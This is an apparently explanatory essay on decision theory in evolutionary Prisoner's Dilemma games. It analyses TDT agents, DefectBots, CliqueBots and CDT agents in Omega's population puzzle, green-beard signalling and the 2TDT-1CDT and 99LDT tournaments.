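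The two-player snowdrift game also has a stable mixture. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to clear it but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Shovelling is therefore better when few others shovel and worse when most do. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors in larger groups when the ratio of benefits to costs is intermediate, and treats them as a generalisation of the snowdrift game. Omega's game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when comparing acts, because defecting always adds 2 children if the others' choices are fixed. It resembles a snowdrift game when comparing types, because the other TDT agents respond to the newcomer's type.

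### Children per round and children per agent

When the two types are equally common, Omega's draw has four possible results.

| Trio | Probability | Children of DefectBots | Children of TDT agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DefectBots | 1/8 | 6 | 0 |
| Two DefectBots, one TDT agent | 3/8 | 4 | 2 |
| One DefectBot, two TDT agents | 3/8 | 8 | 6 |
| Three TDT agents | 1/8 | 0 | 18 |
| Expected total | | 5.25 | 5.25 |

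Each side averages 5.25 children per round. The probabilities behind this figure are exact if Omega may draw the same agent more than once, and nearly exact for a large population if it may not. With 50 agents of each type and no repeats, DefectBots average about 5.27 children per round and TDT agents about 5.21, because trios of a single type are slightly rarer.

Equal totals imply equal fertility only because the two types are equally common. If 60% of the population are DefectBots, they have about 5.3 children per round in total, and the TDT agents have about 3.7. But the DefectBots also fill more of the places, so each one leaves 2.96 children on average, compared with 3.12 for each TDT agent. The TDT share of the population therefore rises.

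The same distinction applies to the claim in orthonormal's post that TDT agents living with DefectBots at the equilibrium reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they would reach on their own. This is true of the whole type's children per round. Three TDT agents have 18 children, while at the equilibrium the type has 5.25 per round, or 29% as many. But DefectBots fill half of the places at the equilibrium, so a trio contains on average only 1.5 TDT agents instead of 3. Each TDT agent that Omega picks leaves an average of 3.5 children, which is 58% of the 6 it would leave in a population without DefectBots. DefectBots do considerable harm to the TDT agents they meet, but even if each TDT agent still left 6 children, the type would have only 9 per round because it fills only half of the places.

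TDT agents tolerate this because they would have one fewer child if they refused. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, posted six days after the puzzle, orthonormal explains that letting defectors free-ride gives an agent the most immediate children but leaves later generations with more defectors. This delayed harm exists only because Omega's rewards are offspring. If the rewards were something the agents valued for itself and had no effect on who played later, taking 3 instead of 2 would also be the best choice in the long run.

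### Does the population always reach an even split?

The puzzle is to prove that the ratio of the two types tends to one to one with probability 1. The published answer key gives a heuristic calculation, which orthonormal acknowledges is not a rigorous proof. It finds the expected change in the DefectBots' share in one round, treats the share as changing smoothly at that rate, and shows that the share rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. A real population changes in random jumps, so a few lucky draws can move the share a long way while the population is small, but hardly at all once it is large.

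*Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* (Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès, 2004) supplies most of what a proof would need. In its model, a population is an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each type. Every round adds or removes a limited number of balls, with probabilities that depend on the current mixture. By an earlier theorem of Schreiber's, if such a population keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, its shares follow the smooth equation more and more closely. Omega's population grows this way because each round removes three agents and adds at least six children. Its mixture must therefore approach one of the smooth equation's rest points: all DefectBots, all TDT agents, or the even split. A further theorem implies that it approaches the even split with positive probability.

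To show that this probability is 1, a proof would have to rule out the other two points. Neither type can die out, since every agent that Omega picks leaves at least 2 children. But a type's share could still shrink towards zero while its numbers grew, if the other type grew faster. Benaïm and colleagues prove that populations do not settle at certain unstable mixtures, but only for mixtures in which every type keeps a positive share. It is hard to imagine the DefectBots' share shrinking to zero, since a rare DefectBot leaves about a third more children than the TDT agents around it. The same outcome for TDT agents is harder to rule out, because their advantage over DefectBots shrinks along with their share. The claim is probably true, but the answer key does not prove it.

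### Other payoffs and larger groups

The even split is a product of the numbers 2 and 3. Suppose instead that defecting earns an agent d children and cooperating gives c children to each of the others, with c greater than d. TDT agents make the same choices as before. Compared with a DefectBot in its place, a TDT agent gains c − d when the others are one of each type, and loses d when both are TDT agents. The gain and the loss balance when

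2xq(c − d) = q²d

Dividing by q and substituting 1 − x for the remaining q gives the DefectBots' share at the equilibrium:

x = d / (2c − d)

With d = 2 and c = 3 this is 2/4, or one half, as before. The post also gives a more extreme example, with payoffs of 200 for defecting and 201 for cooperating, in which DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1. The formula gives the same ratio, since x = 200/202 leaves 2/202 for the TDT agents. A much larger payoff for cooperating makes DefectBots rarer but never eliminates them.

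| Defecting earns | Cooperating gives each other player | DefectBots' share at equilibrium | Fertility at equilibrium | TDT agents' fertility on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 10% | 19.8 | 22 |
| 200 | 201 | 99% | 200.04 | 402 |

In the two-player game, by contrast, the TDT agents' advantage is q(c − d). It is positive whenever c is greater than d, so DefectBots die out at all of these payoffs.

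Larger groups also favour DefectBots. With the original payoffs of 2 and 3, a TDT agent cooperates whenever at least one other member of its group is a TDT agent, however many DefectBots are present. By the same method, DefectBots make up about 70% of the population when Omega draws four agents at a time, and about 78% when it draws five. Two TDT agents still get 3 children each by cooperating, but each now also gives 3 children to each of the two or three DefectBots in the group.

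So far c has been greater than d. Suppose instead that defecting earns a player 200 children and cooperating gives each of the other two players only 199. A TDT agent in a trio with one other TDT agent and a DefectBot compares 199 with 200 and defects. With two other TDT agents, it compares 398 with 200 and still cooperates. DefectBots never receive anything, so their fertility is always 200, while TDT agents have a fertility of 200 + 198q². The DefectBots die out, and the TDT agents end up with 398 children each.

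Raising the gift from 199 to 201 children reduces TDT agents from the whole population to about 1% of it, and nearly halves their fertility. At 201, in a trio of two TDT agents and one DefectBot, each TDT agent gets one more child by cooperating than it would if both defected, but together they give the DefectBot 402 children.

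## Why do agents that cooperate only with their own kind win?

A CliqueBot cooperates if both other players are CliqueBots and defects otherwise. It follows this rule whatever the payoffs, whereas TDT agents are this strict only at payoffs such as 200 for defecting and 199 for cooperating. In orthonormal's puzzle, with the original payoffs of 2 and 3, CliqueBots take over from any starting mixture with TDT agents and DefectBots, without working out what their choice implies about anyone else's.

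### The fertilities of the three types

Populations with three decision theories are usually hard to analyse, because an agent can base its choice on how a second player would treat a third. This population is manageable because DefectBots and CliqueBots are simple programs that do not model the other players. A TDT agent treats a CliqueBot exactly as it treats a DefectBot, because a CliqueBot defects in any trio that contains a TDT agent, whatever the TDT agent does.

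Let x, y and z be the shares of DefectBots, TDT agents and CliqueBots. As before, we can compare what each type would get if it took the place of an agent Omega has picked.

| The other two players | Probability | A DefectBot gets | A TDT agent gets | A CliqueBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two TDT agents | y² | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, one of another type | 2y(1 − y) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two CliqueBots | z² | 2 | 2 | 6 |
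| Any other pair | (1 − y)² − z² | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives

- DefectBots: 2 + 6y²
- TDT agents: 2 + 2y + 2y²
- CliqueBots: 2 + 4z² + 6y²

CliqueBots free-ride on pairs of TDT agents just as DefectBots do, and they also cooperate with one another. They therefore always do better than DefectBots, by 4z². Their lead over TDT agents is 4z² + 4y² − 2y, which is positive except where

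z² + (y − 1/4)² < 1/16

On a graph of z against y, this exception is a half-disc of radius 1/4 whose flat side runs along the bottom from y = 0 to y = 1/2. There, CliqueBots are rare and TDT agents are a minority among DefectBots, so a TDT agent often gains its one extra child by cooperating with a single other TDT agent.

| DefectBots / TDT agents / CliqueBots | DefectBots' fertility | TDT agents' fertility | CliqueBots' fertility |
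|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 2.05 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 49% / 50% / 1% | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 7.76 | 5.88 | 7.76 |
| A third each | 2.67 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 2.02 | 2.11 | 5.26 |

On these formulas, the region where TDT agents do best covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures, though the puzzle's answer key calls it "tiny". The word would suit the version in which defecting earns 200 and cooperating gives 201, where the radius shrinks from 1/4 to 1/202 and the region covers less than 0.01% of the mixtures.

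The answer key is right that the population leaves this region and doesn't come back. Inside it, TDT agents have the highest fertility of the three types, so their share rises until the population reaches the edge. On the edge, TDT agents and CliqueBots do equally well and both do better than DefectBots, so both shares grow in the same proportion and move the population out of the region. If the DefectBots are already gone, CliqueBots out-reproduce TDT agents by at least 0.875 children at every mixture. Like the argument for the even split, this one assumes the shares change smoothly, so it doesn't prove that CliqueBots win with probability 1 either.

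### A very slow invasion

The old equilibrium, with half TDT agents and half DefectBots, lies on the edge of the region. A few CliqueBots introduced there have almost no advantage, because they gain only when Omega draws three of them together. If 1% of the population changes from DefectBots to CliqueBots, each CliqueBot leaves 3.5004 children on average, compared with 3.5 for every other agent.

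If Omega picks everybody once per generation, the CliqueBots need about 3,400 generations to grow from 1% to 2% of the population. They need about 1,100 more to reach 10%, and then only about 65 to reach 90%. In the early stages, luck would matter far more than their advantage if the population were small.

CliqueBots replace DefectBots first. TDT agents and DefectBots have equal fertility when y is one half, however many CliqueBots there are, so the TDT share stays close to one half while the DefectBot share falls. When CliqueBots reach 21% of the population, TDT agents still make up about 48% and DefectBots are down to 31%. The TDT share falls late, but quickly.

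### The agents' goal and the contest's score

In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal explains the result as a sleight of hand. The rules make each TDT agent care only about its immediate children, and the agents choose well for that goal. Readers fault them because the contest scores TDT by its share of the population many generations later.

Suppose instead that TDT agents also value their distant descendants. In a trio with one DefectBot, both TDT agents now defect. Each leaves 2 children instead of 3, and the DefectBot's children fall from 8 to 2. If every TDT agent does this and there are no CliqueBots, TDT agents average 2 + 4q² children each, where q is their share of the population, and DefectBots never have more than 2. The DefectBots die out, and each TDT agent eventually leaves 6 children, instead of the 3.5 it leaves at the even split.

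Long-sighted TDT agents also stop letting CliqueBots free-ride. Each type then cooperates only in trios of its own kind, so the more common type has the higher fertility. This is what orthonormal means by saying that long-sighted TDT agents get at least a fair fight against CliqueBots.

However, refusing to cooperate does not always help TDT agents increase their share of the population. In a trio of two TDT agents and a DefectBot, cooperating produces two more TDT agents and six more DefectBots than refusing does. Since a quarter of these extra children are TDT agents, cooperating raises the TDT share if it is below a quarter and lowers it if it is above.

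TDT agents that start at 1% of the population and refuse to cooperate with free riders from the beginning need more than 2,500 generations to take over. They need about 125 if they wait to refuse until they themselves make up a quarter of the population. A long-sighted agent would have to know the current population shares to follow this policy, but Omega wipes its memory before each game.

In a footnote to the essay, orthonormal concedes that the long-sighted strategy is only heuristically right. Agents that expect Omega to stop soon, or that heavily discount the future, have less reason to give up a child now to benefit later generations.

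#### Descendants or share?

Several readers objected that the TDT agents had not lost. In response to the suggestion that the agents would do better as CliqueBots, one reader replied that they would also make more paperclips if they became paperclip maximisers. Neither change would serve the agents' actual goal.

The commenter wedrifid thought that long-sightedness was only half of the answer. The kind of agent with the largest share of the population wins the contest, but an agent that wants as many descendants as possible may not want the largest share. Given a choice between X descendants who dominate the population and X + 1 who form a minority, it picks the minority and loses. Wedrifid considered the agents' goal naive as well as short-sighted, and thought that a goal matching the contest would be to maximise the proportion of their own kind in the next generation.

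According to wedrifid, correcting either fault is enough in this game, since both corrections lead to the same acts, but some variants require both. But the claim about this game holds only once TDT agents are fairly common. When they make up less than a quarter of the population, an agent that wants to maximise its type's next share should cooperate in a trio with one other TDT agent and a DefectBot, just as a short-sighted agent does. Even so, unless the agents' goal matches the score, the result reflects the goal as well as the decision theory.

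The same problem affects real tournaments. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers contests that reward the top-ranked programs instead of paying each one in proportion to its winnings. A contestant then has an incentive to lower an opponent's score by 100 points if it can do so undetected, even if its own score falls slightly, because the opponent may drop below it in the rankings. TDT agents that refuse a free rider make a similar trade, since each gives up one child and together they deprive the DefectBot of six.

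Oesterheld proposes dividing the competing programs into two groups. Each program plays only against members of the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's failure. This provides less information about each program, because with 40 programs, each would face about half as many opponents as in a full round-robin.

A similar division would not help the TDT agents in Omega's game. If Omega drew the three players from three separate populations with the same mixture of types, each type's fertility would stay the same. DefectBots would still benefit from being matched with two TDT agents, and long-sighted agents would still want their descendants to meet fewer DefectBots.

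#### Does an agent's strategy change whom it meets?

Another commenter, Douglas Knight, objected to an earlier step, the table that tells a TDT agent to cooperate whenever it has at least one copy in its trio. He distinguished two ways of running the game. Omega might divide the whole population into trios, play all the games, and make the children the next generation, in which case a short-sighted agent can consider its own trio in isolation. Or Omega might replace each trio with its children before drawing the next, as the puzzle describes, so that an agent picked late faces a population that earlier games have changed.

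Those earlier games involved agents that reason as it does. If TDT agents tolerate free riders, DefectBots are more common by the time Omega picks a given agent, so that agent is likely to have fewer children. An agent that cares only about its own children therefore has a reason to follow a stricter strategy. To choose correctly, it would have to work out how the population changes under each strategy, which the puzzle's later exercises ask the reader to do.

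The answer also depends on how much an agent values each additional child, since it has to compare gambles. In Knight's variant, a defector always leaves one child, but the number of children that cooperation produces grows with the number of rounds Omega has played. If everybody cooperates, the population grows so fast that Omega may never pick a given agent, whereas if everybody defects, the population stays the same size and Omega eventually picks everyone. A population of only TDT agents therefore defects if they are risk-averse enough to prefer one certain child to a chance of many.

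In the original game, the population grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, so every agent eventually gets a turn. Knight guessed from a rough calculation that an agent that values every child equally would probably still cooperate, but he complained that nobody can tell this from the table.

At first orthonormal defended the puzzle, but then conceded that the simple calculation was not enough and compared the situation to Parfit's Hitchhiker, where an agent's later choice determines whether it gets the lift. It remained unclear whether TDT itself would take the stricter course, because an agent that has seen which players it faces might regard the make-up of the population as settled. TDT refuses to pay in the Counterfactual Mugging, where being willing to pay would have brought a reward only if a coin had landed the other way.

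The goal and the score also still differ despite the concession. An agent that wants many children of its own wants profitable opponents, and eliminating DefectBots happens to provide them. One reader suggested that among CooperateBots, such agents might do best by keeping their own numbers low, to leave plenty of CooperateBots to exploit. He had not checked the example, and orthonormal doubted that anyone could both set up such a favourable match and profit from it.

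#### Payment in money

According to another footnote in the essay, the paradox depends on rewarding agents with children, because free riders do no delayed harm when the rewards leave the population unchanged.

In a fixed population with a third of each type, CliqueBots would still earn more than TDT agents, averaging 3.11 against 2.89. If all the TDT agents copied the CliqueBots and refused to cooperate in mixed trios, they would close the gap but lower their own average to 2.44. The CliqueBots' average would also fall to 2.44, because they could no longer free-ride on the TDT agents.

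### No strategy wins everywhere

The success of CliqueBots depends partly on which other agents are in the population. In the two-player game, a CliqueBot cooperates only with another CliqueBot, and a TDT agent defects against it. The fertilities are 2 + y for TDT agents, 2 + z for CliqueBots and 2 for DefectBots, where y and z are the population shares of TDT agents and CliqueBots. Whichever of these two types starts with the larger share drives out the other. In the three-player game, CliqueBots can invade even when they are rare, because two TDT agents cooperate even when the third player is a CliqueBot.

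A commenter gave a short proof that no strategy can win against every population. CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB are programs that each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. In a population of CliqueBotAs, any other program meets only defectors and gets 2 children, while almost every CliqueBotA gets 6. The same is true of a population of CliqueBotBs. A newcomer could succeed in the first population only by being a CliqueBotA, and it would then fail in the second.

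CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB may be equally good in every other respect. If they make up fractions a and b of the same population, their fertilities are 2 + 4a² and 2 + 4b², so whichever is more common takes over, even if its lead came from a small early accident.

Some populations do not even have a best reply. The same commenter imagined a program that picks a random number, finds the largest whole number in its opponent's source code, and cooperates if the opponent's number is larger. Any opponent could improve its chances by including a larger number, and there is no largest number. A clique whose members treated one another this way could keep outsiders away while the numbers in their code rose from generation to generation.

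#### The cost of refusing CooperateBots

CliqueBots also refuse to cooperate with harmless partners. In a trio of two CliqueBots and a CooperateBot, the CliqueBots defect and get 5 children each, 3 from the CooperateBot and 2 from their own defection. Two TDT agents in the same position cooperate and get 6 each, 3 from the other TDT agent and 3 from the CooperateBot. A commenter called Jack supplied this kind of example, and orthonormal credits him in an essay with showing that CliqueBots do worse in a more mixed population because they are hostile to everyone else.

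The advantage does not last for short-sighted TDT agents. A CooperateBot gives 3 children to every other player, so it raises every type's fertility by the same amount and does not change the formula for the difference in fertility between TDT agents and CliqueBots. The CooperateBots die out, as they do among DefectBots, and then the TDT agents die out too.

Long-sighted TDT agents do better if they refuse to cooperate with DefectBots and CliqueBots but still cooperate in a trio with one other TDT agent and a CooperateBot. In a population with a third each of these TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots, the TDT agents have a fertility of 4.67, the CliqueBots 4.44 and the CooperateBots 2.67. The TDT agents are in the majority by the time the CooperateBots die out, and they then win for the same reason that a larger clique does. They can safely cooperate with CooperateBots because CooperateBots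 always leave fewer children than they do.

Exploiting a CooperateBot can also be a mistake if other programs base their moves on how a program treats CooperateBots. A participant in an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong considered JusticeBots, which cooperate with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot. An entrant who expects to meet more JusticeBots than CooperateBots should cooperate with the CooperateBots and defect against the JusticeBots. The participant concluded that the winner would be whoever best guessed which programs the others would enter.

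In one such contest, a LessWrong tournament, a group of players entered programs that recognised and cooperated with one another. In the rerun that *The Darwin Game* describes, a different program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and outlasted every other entry.

### Secret handshakes and green beards

Game theorists had studied a close relative of the CliqueBot two decades earlier. Arthur Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, which rare invaders can't displace once everybody uses them. Some of these strategies may give everyone a lower payoff than others. Robson introduces a mutant that sends a signal, without lowering its payoff, and looks for the same signal in its opponent. The mutant plays the strategy with the higher payoff against other signallers and the population's usual strategy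 against everyone else, so it loses nothing against players who don't signal.

His main example is a coordination game in which both players want to match, and one way of matching gives a higher payoff than the other. The signallers spread, and the better outcome lasts, because nobody gains by giving the signal and then failing to match.

Robson finds that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, signallers, who cooperate only with players that give their signal, can bring about cooperation only temporarily. The two-player version of Omega's game shows why. If a share h of the population are signallers and the rest are DefectBots, signallers get 3 children when they meet each other and 2 otherwise, so their fertility is 2 + h and they spread. But an impostor that gives the signal and then defects gets 5 from every signaller it meets, so its fertility is 2 + 3h. Once impostors are common, the signal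 is no longer good evidence that a player will cooperate, and players who still trust it get nothing when they meet impostors. If the same players meet repeatedly, Robson argues that the evolution of cooperation is ultimately inevitable. Cooperation can then be stable in its own right, as the better outcome is in the coordination game.

Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, extend the model to signals that may be costly. They also find that a population of defectors is vulnerable to mutants who cooperate with fellow signallers and defect against everyone else. In the published version, they show that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare. So although impostors can undermine any particular handshake, they don't necessarily end cooperation for good.

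On AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players could read one another's programs. Many entrants used a kind of handshake, cooperating if the opponent's code contained a particular string of characters and defecting otherwise. Filan doubts that the strategy quite makes sense on reflection, and Robson's impostors suggest why, since a defector can include the string too. But he thinks such shortcuts can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

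Biologists call the genetic counterpart a green-beard gene. William Hamilton described the idea in the 1960s, and Richard Dawkins later named it after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene helps its own copies even when the carriers are not close relatives. It has the same weakness as the handshake, because a mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness receives help without giving any.

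The weakness disappears if the badge and the behaviour are inseparable. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, one gene produces an adhesion protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells, so a cell can't display the protein without also sticking to other carriers. Carriers pull one another into the cooperating group and tend to leave non-carriers behind.

CliqueBots get the same protection by reading each other agent's whole program. A program that includes every line of a CliqueBot but adds an instruction to defect is a different program, so CliqueBots defect against it. If they checked only for a signal, an impostor in a trio with two of them would get 8 children, as a DefectBot does with two short-sighted TDT agents.

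The check that protects these agents also shuts out programs that would have cooperated. LaVictoire et al. (2014) point out that CliqueBots can cooperate only if their designers have coordinated beforehand, since exchanging source code is not enough when the designers have written their programs differently. They give this as a reason to look for agents that can cooperate based on what the other program does. In Omega's game, common descent replaces prior agreement, but only if the check allows small differences. Omega makes each child a near-copy of its parent, so a CliqueBot that required an exact match could defect against its own children.

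## What if agents cannot recognise their copies?

So far, agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could read each other's source code, or at least received a signal of each other's type. TDT agents could therefore defect when they had no copy to cooperate with. If an agent knows nothing about its opponent, it has to treat copies and strangers alike, and if it cooperates, defectors benefit too.

### Wei Dai's games of 2009

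The commenter Wei Dai imagined two people designing agents for a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden source code. He argued that each designer should build an agent that defects, because the other agent can't see which kind it is facing. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was assuming the designers think alike, since he predicted the same choice for both. Designers who think alike can do better by both building agents that cooperate.

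Dai responded with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect but doesn't harm his ability to build agents. If everybody else cooperates, he takes their money. One reader thought the designer was simply lucky. Nobody could copy his success by giving himself a lesion, because that would be a deliberate decision to defect.

In August 2009 Dai gave a cleaner example with three agents. Omega has built two TDT agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, and a human submits the third. Omega shows the third agent's code to the first two. It then picks two of the three at random and has them play a Prisoner's Dilemma without telling either whom it faces. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

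Suppose the player submits a CDT agent. A TDT agent that Omega draws is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. If it cooperates, its copy does too, so its expected payoff is 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever Omega draws it. If the player had submitted a TDT agent instead, that agent would have got only 5, because all three would have cooperated. So the player should submit a CDT agent even if the player's own decision theory is TDT.

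The puzzle became known as 2TDT-1CDT. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference is larger. A TDT agent still cooperates, since it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The CDT agent therefore gets 5, whereas a third TDT agent in its place would have got 3.

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists the puzzle among the problems he considers unsolved. His later version is a population game in which random pairs of agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Most agents follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and no agent knows which theory the others follow.

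### How common do copies have to be?

Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector, so that T > R > P > S. Suppose that a fraction p of a TDT agent's possible opponents are copies of it and the rest are CDT agents, which always defect. The TDT agent compares

- cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
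- defecting: P

It cooperates when p is greater than

(P − S) / (R − S)

T does not appear in this threshold, so TDT agents keep cooperating no matter how much a defector gains at their expense. In a large population, CDT agents average pT + (1 − p)P. They do better than TDT agents by p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), which is positive for every p.

If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. As long as TDT agents cooperate, they average 2p and CDT agents average 1 + 2p.

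| TDT share | TDT agents' choice | TDT agents' payoff | CDT agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cooperate | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| 75% | Cooperate | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 51% | Cooperate | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| 40% | Defect | 1 | 1 |

If Omega gives agents children as their reward, selection lowers the TDT share of the population until cooperation stops. If TDT agents start at 99% and children replace their parents, the TDT share falls to 53% after ten generations and 36% after eleven. By then everybody defects and has one child. Since the two types behave identically, selection no longer favours either. If chance brings the TDT share back above one half, TDT agents start cooperating again and CDT agents regain their advantage.

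TDT agents drive out the defectors in two-player games of this kind when source code is visible. If the code is hidden, the CDT agents win, but each ends up getting 1, about half of what the TDT agents got at the start.

The TDT agents are not mistaken about their situation. In the discussion under Dai's 2023 post, one commenter did not think the puzzle was a serious problem for TDT. The commenter argued that it is always an advantage if others believe their choices are linked to yours and you know they are not, just as it is an advantage to know you can get away with cheating. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said that nobody is tricked, because everyone knows the population includes CDT agents and can assign the correct probability to meeting one.

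#### Cooperating some of the time

The threshold assumes that an agent either cooperates or defects outright. *How mixed strategies make a difference in the one-shot prisoner’s dilemma* (2025) argues that randomising can stabilise some cooperation where people had thought it impossible. For copies, the effect depends on the payoffs. Suppose that TDT agents cooperate with probability c, each using its own source of chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they average

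1 + (4p − 1)c − pc²

The best probability of cooperating, c, is above zero whenever p exceeds 1/4, whereas always cooperating beats always defecting only if p exceeds 1/3. At p = 0.3, cooperating a third of the time yields 1.03, compared with 1 for always defecting and 0.9 for always cooperating. Randomising helps because two copies sometimes make different moves, which earns them a total of 5, more than the average of the 6 they get if both cooperate and the 2 they get if both defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, randomising has no such benefit, because different moves earn a total of 3, which is exactly the average of 4 for both cooperating and 2 for both defecting.

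CDT agents still do better than the randomisers, by c + pc². But as p falls towards 1/4, the best c falls towards zero, so cooperation fades out gradually and the CDT agents' advantage shrinks.

### Ninety-nine against one

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considers a tournament in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent each play everybody else once, without seeing any code. The LDT agents cooperate and the CDT agent defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each LDT agent gets 2 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and nothing from the CDT agent, for a total of 196. The CDT agent gets 3 from each of its 99 opponents, for a total of 297. If the LDT agents defected, all 100 players would get 99.

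Jaime Sevilla Molina, who suggested these payoffs in a comment, didn't see how LDT was losing. (He gave the LDT agents' totals as 198 and 100, which are slightly too high.) If the agents want points, cooperating is a good choice, because an LDT agent would only lower its own total by defecting, and the CDT agent's larger total doesn't reduce the LDT agent's.

The reply is less helpful to someone who has not yet chosen a decision theory. A player who joins the 99 LDT agents gets 297 by following CDT and 198 by following LDT. The argument from winnings, which Oesterheld and Conitzer mention as an objection to CDT in Newcomb's problem, counts against LDT in this tournament.

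Yudkowsky discussed this difficulty in 2009. He compared submitting a CDT agent to submitting a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. He argued that TDT agents may keep cooperating if they seldom meet the cardboard, and that the cardboard's winnings don't make it more rational than they are. But he admitted that he had to be careful with this argument, because he also held that a piece of cardboard reading "only take box B" is smarter than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

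Sevilla also considered a tournament that rewards only a higher score than the CDT agent's. No fixed choice wins it for the LDT agents, since they fall behind if they cooperate and tie if they defect. A CDT agent in an LDT agent's place could not win it either. (Yudkowsky's other defence is that the tournament is unfair, because it gives the LDT agents 98 opponents that mirror their choices and gives the CDT agent none.)

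### The advantage of a small group

The CDT agent may succeed more because it differs from the majority than because it uses CDT. Yudkowsky imagines replacing it with LDT-Prime, an agent whose algorithm differs just enough from the others' that it does not see its choice as linked to theirs. LDT-Prime defects and gets 297, as the CDT agent did, and it also does better than CDT in problems like Newcomb's.

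Yudkowsky had argued more generally in 2009 that if an agent belongs to a large group whose members reason alike, defecting makes its opponent much more likely to defect too. In a small group the effect is weaker, so the agent loses less by defecting. Suppose that the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, that a group makes up a fraction g of the population, and that its members' choices have no link to anybody else's. If they all cooperate, each gains an average of 2g from the others' cooperation and gives up the 1 it would have got by defecting, so cooperation is worthwhile only if g exceeds 1/2.

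Two such groups can follow the same decision theory and still make opposite choices because of their sizes. If they make up 80% and 20% of the population, the larger one cooperates and averages 1.6 per game, while the smaller one defects and averages 2.6.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion concluded that members of the larger group are at a disadvantage because they care about more agents, not because of their decision theory. An individual member would not switch to selfishness, because that would make its group worse off. Dai objected that TDT agents do not care about one another. A TDT agent would exploit another if it could do so without consequences for itself, for instance if it alone decided whether to attack. The commenter had already said they did not know how to formalise the difference between agents that cooperate because they care and those that do so because they reason well.

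Dai also pointed out that the situation isn't symmetrical. If two CDT agents play with one TDT agent, the TDT agent is in the minority but does no better than the others, since everyone defects and gets 1. An agent in the minority does better only if the majority cooperates, which CDT agents don't do.

#### Why an agent cannot choose to leave

If small groups do better, a TDT agent in a large group might try to get into a smaller one, for instance by checking some random feature of its surroundings and defecting if it found a rare pattern. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't work, because everyone else in the group has the same reason to check the random feature, so the whole group makes the decision to leave together. He suggested that being uncorrelated with others might be a resource that one can use up but not renew.

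Small groups that deliberate about their size face a similar problem. Suppose a population consists of five equal groups, each making up 20%. Members of each group would gain 0.4 from cooperating but give up 1, so everybody defects and gets 1. But according to Yudkowsky, small groups that all reason this way form one large correlated group, whose members would get 2 each by cooperating.

This makes LDT-Prime hard to classify. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected that a single agent with slightly different code might well defect against the rest, and thought that a CDT agent's advantage comes from being able to decide differently from the majority. Dai answered that the general hope is that differences in code, even large ones, will not break the link between UDT agents. Otherwise, the claim that they cooperate would matter little in practice, since independently built agents are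 unlikely to have identical code.

A defender of LDT can't easily claim both that LDT-Prime is possible and that LDT agents cooperate robustly. If slight differences are enough to separate two agents, LDT-Prime is possible, but cooperation between LDT agents is fragile. If they are not enough, cooperation is robust, but an LDT variant that wins the tournament has to respond differently from the others to this same problem, and the defender has to explain why the others don't respond as it does.

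### Partial recognition

Agents may know something about an opponent without reading its code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know how similar they are. Topper's noisy signals of type are another example. His payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 give the same game as 3, 2, 1 and 0 on a different scale.

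How good does such a signal have to be? Suppose that a population consists of UDT agents, with share p, and CDT agents. Each player receives an independent signal of the opponent's type that is right with probability a, which is more than one half. UDT agents choose a policy for both signals in advance. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their average payoffs are

- always cooperating: 2p
- cooperating only if the signal indicates a copy: p + a
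- always defecting: 1

Following the signal is the best of these policies if a is greater than both p and 1 − p. CDT agents then average 1 + 2p(1 − a), because they benefit only when the signal wrongly marks them as UDT agents. UDT agents average more if p is greater than (1 − a)/(2a − 1).

| UDT share, with a 90% accurate signal | UDT agents' policy | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Always defect | Neither |
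| 10% to 12.5% | Follow the signal | CDT agents |
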